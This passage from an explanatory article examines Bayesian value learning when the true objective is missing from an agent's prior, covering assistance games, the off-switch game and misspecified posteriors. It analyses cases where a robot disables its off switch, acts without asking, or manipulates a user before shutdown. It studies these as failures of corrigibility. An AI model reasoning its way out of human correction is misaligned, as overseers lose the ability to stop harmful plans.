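# Bayesian value learning when the true objective is missing from the prior

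## Reward-uncertain agents and the support of a prior

Value learning is the part of AI research that studies machines that learn what people want instead of being given an objective by their designers. Researchers study it because people specify objectives badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so it earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again.

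The designers of a reward-uncertain agent give it a probability distribution over many reward functions that the human might have, rather than a single one. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, higher for better. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward across the distribution, and it updates the probabilities using what the human does as evidence. Part of the appeal is safety, since an agent that is unsure what its human wants has a reason to let her overrule it. But the agent's actions, its learning and its reason to defer all depend on which reward functions the designers included in the distribution.

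### Bayes' rule and a probability of zero

Suppose a household robot has two hypotheses about what Maria wants in the morning, coffee or tea, and starts with probability 0.5 on each. These starting probabilities are its prior. It also has an estimate of what she would do in either case: if she wants tea she fills the kettle 90 per cent of the time, and if she wants coffee only 30 per cent, because she usually uses the machine. This morning she fills the kettle. Bayes' rule tells the robot to multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis (the likelihood), and then to divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

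P(tea | kettle) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The result, 0.75, is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next morning.

Suppose Maria wants neither. She drinks hot water with lemon, which the designers never thought of, so the robot gives it a prior probability of zero. Someone who wants lemon water always fills the kettle, so the likelihood of that observation is 1, but the product is 0 × 1 = 0, and dividing by the total leaves it at zero. Maria can take a lemon from the bowl every day for a year, and the robot will still only move probability between coffee and tea. It can also become very confident in the wrong answer, because the odds on tea triple each time she fills the kettle, and after five such mornings the robot considers tea more than 99 per cent likely.

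The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives positive probability. Where the hypotheses form a continuum, no single value has positive probability, and the support is the set of values whose every neighbourhood does. A prior is misspecified if its support leaves out the truth. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses the term outside Bayesian work. It applies it to direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between answers, in cases where the true reward lies outside the set of reward functions that the model can represent.

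### Reading a reward function off behaviour

The figures of 90 and 30 per cent are arbitrary. A working system needs a general rule for how likely a person with a given reward function is to take a given action. This rule, called a human model, supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The simplest rule is that people act optimally, which is the classic assumption in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents algorithms for IRL, where a key difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything,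 for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify the reward function, so the inference also depends on the prior.

Strict optimality also lets zeros back in by another door. If the human model gives mistakes a probability of zero, then a single slip by the human multiplies her true reward function by zero, and it is gone for good even though the prior included it. A common alternative is a noisily rational human, who chooses better actions more often and whose errors are rarer the more they cost:

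P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)), with the sum over all available actions a′

Here s is the situation, θ labels a reward function, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward under θ that the human can expect if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses the better action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses this form and describes its two limits. As β approaches 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she picks only the best actions. With β = 3 and two actions, she takes the better one about 95 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit of reward, and about 57 per cent if it is better by a tenth of a unit. No action has probability zero, so no single observation can eliminate a hypothesis.

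Designers still have to guess how much noise to assume in the human's behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that watched a human move across a grid, inferred a reward function from her path, and then acted on it. They varied how close to optimal the robot expected her to be, and it did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it expected random movement, and when it expected perfect movement, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

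### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why plain IRL is a poor way to build an assistant. First, a robot that adopted a human's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning, rather than wanting the human to get hers. That is easy to fix. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the human acts as if no robot were there, whereas a person who knows that a robot is learning from her can teach it.

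The game that they propose has an ancestor in the work of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*; Fern and colleagues had published a short version under the same title in 2007. In their model an assistant watches a user whose goal it cannot see (a dish she is cooking, a folder she is looking for) and updates its probabilities over a finite set of goals by Bayes' rule. The user is part of the environment and follows her own policy whatever the assistant makes of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned her into a player. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and "assistance game" is now the more common name. It consists of:

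- S, a set of world states;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive if the parameter is θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the starting state and the parameter, which both players know;
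- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A starting state and a θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so neither behavior has to be programmed as a separate aim.

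In the game as defined, chance draws θ from the robot's own prior, so the true parameter cannot fall outside the support of that prior.

In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, and the prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if and only if θ is below 1/3. When the robot sees two staples, it rules out all values of 1/3 or more. Its posterior is uniform over the remaining values, and it acts on their mean, 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

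The human can do better by teaching the robot. If she considered only the two items she makes herself, she would make one of each only when θ = 0.5. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, giving up a little immediate reward to show the robot that an even split suits her.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a faster way to solve such games that does not require the human to be rational. The method let them handle larger sets of reward parameters, though these sets were still fixed in advance.

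### Improbable, nearly right, or missing

Giving a true hypothesis a low prior probability mostly just slows learning. If Maria's robot had started with a 1 per cent probability that she wanted tea, five mornings with the kettle would have raised it above 70 per cent.

A delay in learning the true objective can cause harm. Lazarski and Fisac describe a human and a robot building with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the finished shape needs either two more at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The human wants two at the side, so she puts her block there. If the robot assumes she acts as if alone, her move is only two-to-one evidence for her shape, because someone building the other shape would also start at the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the true shape was b, its posterior can reach at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is less than a half, so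 the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. It would also have completed the wrong shape if she had started on top. Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot instead assume the human chooses her moves with its inferences in mind. A block at the side then indicates only one shape, and the posterior approaches 1 as her assumed rationality increases, from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. They work through an example with a prior of 0.01. With a prior of exactly 0, the posterior stays at 0 however the robot interprets her moves.

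A misspecified prior may hardly matter if it includes a value close to the true one. Suppose the designers of the office-supplies robot had listed only eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the true value is 0.45. The robot can never learn the true value. If it settles on 0.4, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.55 = 49.5 to the human, while the best choice would have been worth 50. The robot's regret, which is the difference between the value it could have produced by knowing θ and the value it does produce, is only 0.5.

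The true objective's absence from the prior matters a great deal when nothing in the support is close to it. Suppose the human's storeroom is full, so that each further item of either kind lowers her reward by one unit, and the robot also has the option of making nothing. No θ between 0 and 1 represents this preference. Under every θ in that range, the best production run is worth at least 50 and making nothing is worth 0, so the robot makes at least 90 unwanted items whatever she does beforehand and however it interprets her. Even great uncertainty about θ does not make the robot cautious, because its hypotheses differ only on the relative value of paperclips and staples, and all of them wrongly rank production above making nothing.

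Fern and colleagues measured a modest benefit from widening a prior's support. An existing desktop tool guessed which folder a user wanted, but it considered only folders she had opened before and the folders above those, so a new folder had probability zero. Fern and colleagues mixed in a uniform distribution over all 226 folders. On 810 recorded requests, with a simulated user, the average number of clicks fell from 1.37 to 1.32, and from 1.34 to 1.23 when the assistant revised its guesses as the user clicked. The stakes were low because a user could ignore a bad suggestion and find the folder herself. The fix was possible only because a computer can list all its folders, and nobody has a comparable list of possible human preferences.

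### The set of preferences in current theory

Fern and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They assume a known set of goals and call dropping the assumption "more problematic" because an assistant observes states and actions but never goals. They respond that designers can often write down a set of goals that is perhaps incomplete but still lets the assistant be useful.

Twelve years later, the theory has advanced in other respects but still assumes that the true objective is among the candidates. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference may change from round to round but always comes from a preference space Θ of fixed size N. In each round, the human sees her preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward. Over a long run,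 the paper's algorithms secure at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies in hindsight would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The open problems it lists include longer interactions under one preference and assistants with private information of their own, but not preferences outside Θ.

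That has limited bearing on the agents discussed here, because the method is not Bayesian and the assistant observes the actual reward after every round, so it can correct errors without relying on a list of hypotheses. Most of these agents do not observe the reward and have to infer it from what people do. Lazarski and Fisac's robot is one of them, and there too Θ and the prior over it are given and known to both players.

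The case for deference also depends on the support of the agent's prior. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove that a reward-uncertain robot gains by letting a rational human switch it off, provided it assigns some probability to its plan being good for her and some to its being bad. They leave the effects of misspecification to future work. The support can also be a fixed list of moral theories among which an agent divides its credence, and that list may be incomplete. If the prior excludes the truth, what does either kind of agent come to believe, and does it still have a reason to defer?

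## The off-switch game: why a well-specified agent defers

A robot built to fetch coffee can't do so if it's switched off. If the robot is certain that coffee is all that matters, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game, an assistance game reduced to a single decision, to see whether uncertainty about the human's preferences removes that reason.

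### The rules and the incentive to wait

The robot has one plan, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act, which means carrying out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it (worth U);
- switch itself off (worth 0);
- wait, which means showing her the plan and leaving the switch in working order. She then either lets the plan go ahead (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

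Both players receive the same payoff. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

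The robot waits if Δ is positive. Δ depends only on the robot's beliefs about the plan and about the human, not on the true value of U.

The robot can gain by waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, letting the plan through with a fixed probability p, waiting would have an expected value of p·E[U]. This is never more than max(E[U], 0), which the robot can get without waiting, so it would have no reason to keep its switch working.

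### Waiting as free information

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a rational human, who lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. A robot that waits for her decision receives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, the same holds on average. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and Δ cannot be negative.

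The size of Δ follows from the same comparison. Waiting beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min( P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0] )

If the robot assigns some probability to the plan being harmful and some to it being beneficial, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision and loses no utility by waiting for it.

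Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. (These numbers and the variations on them below are invented, not taken from the paper.) Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the robot waits for a rational human, she approves the good plan and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The incentive to wait is therefore 5, the expected loss that she prevents, even though the robot is 90 per cent sure its plan is good.

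### Taking the bad case out of the prior

Now suppose that the designers never thought of whatever makes the plan worth −50. The robot believes the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and +6 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 9.6, and so does waiting for a rational human, because the robot expects her to approve in either case. The incentive to defer is therefore zero, and the robot is indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

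Any chance of human error breaks the tie in favour of acting. If the robot thinks she will wrongly stop a good plan with probability ε, waiting is worth 9.6 × (1 − ε), so the incentive to wait is −9.6ε. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the incentive is about −0.1 and the robot acts. It does the same calculation, and still acts, even if the plan's true value is −50 and she would have stopped it at once. If the prior included the bad case, the robot would wait even for a much less reliable human. Suppose she stops a good plan or allows a bad one with probability ε in each case. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14ε, which is more than the 4 from acting as long as ε is below about 36 per cent.

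To have an incentive to wait, the robot needs some hypothesis under which the action is harmful, but that hypothesis doesn't have to be the true one. A robot with the hypotheses +10 and −5, again at 0.9 and 0.1, also leaves out the true value of −50, yet by Theorem 1 it still has a reason to wait. If the harmful hypothesis is too mild, though, the incentive is weak. Here waiting is worth 9 and acting 8.5, and the difference disappears once the human errs more than about 5 per cent of the time.

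When the human is fallible, a bad case that is in the prior can also have too little probability to affect what the robot does. If the hypotheses are again +10 and −50 and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot waits only if the probability it gives −50 exceeds about 1 per cent. Below that, it acts as it would with the bad case missing, though later evidence could still raise the probability enough to make it wait.

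### How much human error the robot should tolerate

"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example of a human who should not have an off switch: a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler might press the button for any reason or none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain of U, the human's utility, waiting for the human's decision is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

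Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They treat an irrational human as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she has her own utility function, and otherwise she has its exact negative and picks the worse option on purpose. Since she has only two options, this covers every kind of mistake. The value of waiting then depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each of those two cases. It equals

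P(good) × P(she approves | good) × E[U | good] + P(bad) × P(she approves | bad) × E[U | bad]

(This is the version in their proof. The theorem as printed has a slip in the second term.)

In the example with +10 and −50, catching every bad plan adds 5 to the robot's expected payoff from waiting, while blocking every good plan subtracts 9. Even a human who never misses a bad plan is therefore not worth waiting for if she blocks more than 5/9 of the good ones. The formula multiplies her skill at catching bad plans by the robot's own probability that the plan is bad. If a one-sided prior sets that probability to zero, only her false alarms affect the value of waiting.

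Theorem 2 of the original paper assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity for normal distributions gives E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. After subtracting max(μ, 0), what remains is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

A correction occurs when the human overrides the robot's best guess, either by stopping a plan it would have carried out or by approving one it would have dropped. The slope π′ measures her responsiveness, which is how quickly she becomes more likely to approve as the plan gets better. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices track what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her corrections were independent of U.

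Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple threshold for a noisily rational human with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). Here a *larger* β means more errors, the reverse of the β in the formula for noisy rationality given earlier. The robot waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The belief in +10 or −50 has a mean of 4 and a variance of 324. A robot with a normal belief of the same mean and variance would wait for any human with β up to 40.5. A human with a β of 40.5 judges poorly, letting through a plan worth −50 more than a fifth of the time and blocking a plan worth +10 about 44 per cent of the time. The belief in +10 or +6 has a mean of 9.6 and a variance of 1.44, so the same calculation gives a limit of 0.075. A human with that β makes the wrong choice about once in 600,000 decisions when one unit is at stake.

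A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, so the true U can't fall outside the support in Theorem 2, but this guarantees little in practice. With a mean of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, zero is eight standard deviations below the mean, so the robot treats a harmful plan as all but impossible.

### Overconfident or ineffective

Uncertainty about what its customer wants makes a robot easier to correct, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a designer who knows how preferences vary among potential customers, but not which customer the robot will serve. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what a plan is worth to her, and the designer can program the robot to treat the indication as noisier than it is, which strengthens its incentive to wait for her approval. The robot produced the most value when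 its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. Past that point, more uncertainty meant less value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more plans to choose from. A robot that has no idea what its customer wants will wait for her approval, but it has no good way of choosing which plan to show her.

The simulated designer could get the balance right because the customers came from a known distribution. The paper leaves open what happens when they don't.

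Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, come closer to how a designer might build such a robot, because theirs learns its uncertainty from data. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. In their running example she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. From these choices the robot infers a probability distribution over her whole utility function, and then it decides whether to try a new recipe, stay with the old one or let her choose. The results fall into four cases:

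| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational human** | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Error-prone human** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her error rate and the robot's uncertainty |

If messages have a cost, the upper left cell changes too, and a certain robot never defers even to a rational human.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept some approximation of the full distribution sometimes did. In the formal game, a robot without uncertainty is also right, because both players know the prior and it describes the human correctly. But Benavoli and colleagues note that the four results would still hold if the certain robot were wrong.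 They think a real application is unlikely to have a shared, correct prior, and they leave the effect of the choice of prior to future work.

Their conclusion that a robot must be uncertain about an error-prone human's preferences to defer to her applies to robots that maximise her expected utility, but not necessarily to other designs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Nayebi (2025) on an agent whose objectives have a strict order of priority, and which provably accepts correction without uncertainty about preferences.

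### Further conditions on the result

Theorem 1 also depends on what the two players can observe. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

The human must also have the machine's relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that helps to delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant observes which version the deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that fits is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new system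 (−1). If the assistant always waits for her approval, her best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, which averages 1.75. The human is perfectly rational, she and the assistant share an objective, and the prior is correct, yet the best joint policy sometimes bypasses her. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is still optimal if the human's observations include everything relevant in the assistant's. Short of that, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less often.

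Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out the conditions for assistance games in a more general shutdown problem, where the machine may be able to influence the human before she gives an instruction. They call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, judged by what she can observe. This is not the same as obedience. A chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, and then does the opposite, can be shutdown aligned. Their Proposition 18 gives four conditions under which an agent playing an assistance game has this property:

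1. By the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows the human's values from what it has observed.
2. Its decision settles whether it actually shuts down.
3. The human does not ask for shutdown when it would be better to let the agent continue.
4. The agent knows what the human has observed.

The first condition is the demanding one, and an agent whose prior leaves out the human's values can't meet it.

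Shutdown alignment implies obedience only under further assumptions, one of which resembles the condition in Theorem 1. Whenever the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when she should, the agent must assign some probability to shutdown being the better outcome. The robot that assigns probability only to +10 and +6 violates this assumption. Carey and Everitt say their conditions hold only in restricted circumstances, and they list an inaccurate prior among the known reasons such agents ignore instructions.

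### Neth's objections

Neth's (2025) philosophical critique, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the comparison with free information. The theorem on the value of information (Good, 1967) applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can reasonably turn down free evidence because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible machine should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argues that any such probability, however small, makes it optimal to refuse free information in at least some situations, but his argument does not establish how common those situations would be.

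His other objection seems more serious to me than the one about information—

it needs no unusual decision theory, only a human whose answers sometimes mislead. Rob, a personal assistant, is considering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob's belief about what the booking is worth to her is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, so the advantage is small to begin with. Now let her answer mislead with probability ε, because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent Rob books without asking.

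Rob meets all of Good's assumptions in this example and still values information. But deferring involves more than learning, because a robot that defers has to do what Alice says, whereas one that only learns can listen to her and then book the hotel anyway. At an error rate of 2 per cent, listening without having to obey is worth 40 to Rob, and deferring is worth slightly less.

Neth accepts that if Rob's prior is reasonable, Rob is right not to defer, since a "no" from Alice is quite likely to be a mistake. But the off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer even if its designers couldn't write down the right reward function. If people's answers can mislead, the robot's deference depends on its prior, and Neth sees no reason to think that a correct prior over human preferences is any easier to write down than a correct reward function. He borrows an example from Stuart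 Russell, who helped devise the game, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange permanently. If its prior makes it confident enough that people would accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

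## What a Bayesian learner concludes when every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner whose prior leaves out the truth usually becomes almost certain of one of its wrong hypotheses as data come in, typically the one that predicts the data best. Statisticians worked out most of this theory for coins, curves and classifiers. It also applies to robots that learn from human choices, since Bayes' rule is the same whatever the hypotheses are about.

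The theory measures how wrong a hypothesis is by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. If P(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and Q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)), with the sum over all possible observations x

This is zero if Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise. It is large if Q gives a low probability to things that happen often, and infinite if Q gives probability zero to anything that happens at all.

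### The least wrong hypothesis wins

Take two hypotheses, A and B, and n independent observations x₁ to xₙ. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio per observation, so on a logarithmic scale the evidence adds up:

ln(posterior odds of A to B) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(A(xᵢ) / B(xᵢ))

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under the true distribution P, which is D(P‖B) − D(P‖A). The odds therefore grow roughly like exp(n · [D(P‖B) − D(P‖A)]). If A has the smaller divergence, its posterior probability approaches 1, even if A is badly wrong. If both prior probabilities are nonzero, the prior odds affect only how much data this takes.

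Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 30 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Their divergences from the truth are 0.087 and 0.223 per toss. If the learner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds become exp(100 × 0.136), or about 800,000 to 1, in favour of 30 per cent.

Anyone who looked at the tosses without the learner's prior would reject both hypotheses. A coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of producing 50 or more heads in 100 tosses. But the learner's posterior doesn't show this, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data under all the listed hypotheses, and a poor fit that they all share cancels out. Only their relative fit affects the posterior, unless the designers have reserved some probability for hypotheses they didn't list.

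*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) established the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the actual distribution of the data. If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior need not converge.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those for an unknown curve. Their main theorem shows that the posterior gathers around the best available hypothesis, and it also gives a rate. Let εₙ be a distance that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, though not too fast. The posterior probability of everything further than a fixed multiple of εₙ from the best hypothesis goes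 to zero if:

- the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- the best hypothesis has a finite divergence from the truth, and no other hypothesis gives the data a probability that is, on average, infinitely many times higher;
- the prior gives the hypotheses close to the best one a probability of at least exp(−L·n·εₙ²), for some constant L;
- the set of hypotheses is not too complex, in the sense that at most exp(n·εₙ²) convex groups cover the hypotheses at any given larger distance from the best one, and the data can reliably tell each group apart from it.

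The condition on complexity is needed. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts positive probability on every KL neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. For a short list of fixed hypotheses with a single best member, the law of large numbers is enough to show that the posterior concentrates on that member.

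Modeling the human as strictly optimal can violate the finite-divergence condition. If every listed objective gives probability zero to something the human does, all the divergences are infinite and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Modeling the human as noisily rational avoids this. Independence is harder to ensure, because a robot that acts on its beliefs changes the situations in which it observes the human. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect their own data in this way, and note that the actions sometimes never converge.

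### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

If the learner's two hypotheses are now that the fair coin lands heads 25 or 75 per cent of the time, both have a divergence of 0.144, so the data favour neither in the long run. The odds still don't stay near even. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75 per cent by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses this difference has a standard deviation of 10. A run with 55 heads and 45 tails, which is unremarkable for a fair coin, gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. More than a third of runs are at least that lopsided in one direction or the other, and only about 8 per cent end in an exact tie.

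More data make the false confidence worse. After 10,000 tosses, the lead of heads over tails has a standard deviation of 100, and a lead of that size gives odds of 3¹⁰⁰. The favoured hypothesis can also change, because the lead is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove more generally that when two models fit equally badly and the sample is large, the posterior probability of the first model is close to 1 with probability one half, and otherwise close to 0. They add that an exact tie is unlikely in practice, but two models can fit closely enough for the same thing to happen at realistic sample sizes, as researchers have found when reconstructing evolutionary trees.

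*Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) calls this result Berk's paradox. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses a close relative, the fair-balance paradox, using ranges of bias instead of single values. Suppose the coin is fair, one hypothesis covers every bias towards heads above some minimum, and the other covers the same biases towards tails. One of the two ends up with a posterior near 1. If the ranges extend to one half, the final probability of a bias towards heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner then discovers that the chance of heads is very close to one half, because its prior includes values near one half, but its answer about which way the coin is biased is still arbitrary. Autzen argues that a reasonable method should give neither false hypothesis strong support here, though he grants that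 Bayesian inference behaves much better when one hypothesis is closer to the truth.

Arbitrary confidence can make a robot much less willing to defer to a person. Suppose two objectives predict her behaviour equally badly and, as in the off-switch example, a plan is worth +10 under one and −50 under the other. At even odds, the robot waits for her decision even if she chooses wrongly up to one time in six. At 59,000 to 1 in favour of +10, it waits only if she errs less than about once in 12,000 decisions. With a different random sample of her behaviour, the robot could have been just as confident that the plan was worth −50.

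### When the posterior misses even the best hypothesis

The conditions in these theorems can fail in fairly ordinary problems. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which a Bayesian learner never finds its best hypothesis, however much data it sees.

The learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 using an infinite list of classifiers. One is good, with an error rate of, say, 20 per cent, and the rest are bad, with an error rate of 30 per cent. The bad ones are always right on easy examples and guess at random on hard ones, so 60 per cent of the examples must be hard. The learner's model is misspecified because it treats each classifier's errors as noise unrelated to the input.

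After 100 examples, about 60 of them hard, any given bad classifier has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of having classified every hard one correctly. But the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰ entries has probably made no errors. If the prior falls off slowly along the list, roughly in proportion to 1/k for the kth entry, that lucky classifier's prior is lower by a factor of about 2⁶⁰. The good classifier's errors lower its likelihood by a factor of about 2⁷², so the posterior favors the lucky classifier by around 2¹², or 4,000 to 1. As the data accumulate, the lucky classifier starts to make errors, but by then another one further down the list has made none, and its margin over the good classifier is larger.

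The law of large numbers holds for each classifier separately, but not for the whole infinite list at once. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20 per cent, the Bayesian learner's error rate can stay as high as almost 36 per cent. This result holds for any prior probability below 1 on the best classifier. If the model had contained the truth, any positive prior probability on it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Grünwald and Langford point out that the failure can't occur when the set of classifiers is finite or otherwise simple enough.

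Their example was artificial, as they acknowledged. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in simulations of a standard statistical task, fitting a curve through points. For half of the points, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus random noise. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The best curve is a flat line at zero, which is also the simplest and has substantial prior probability. The model's only error is assuming equal noise everywhere. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), which look easy to fit, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

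In a version with a large but finite number of parameters, the learner eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the problem arises because a blend of many wrong hypotheses can predict the data better than any one of them, so the posterior need not concentrate on the best one. They leave open how often this happens with real data.

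### Down-weighting the evidence

Their remedy is to make the learner update more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

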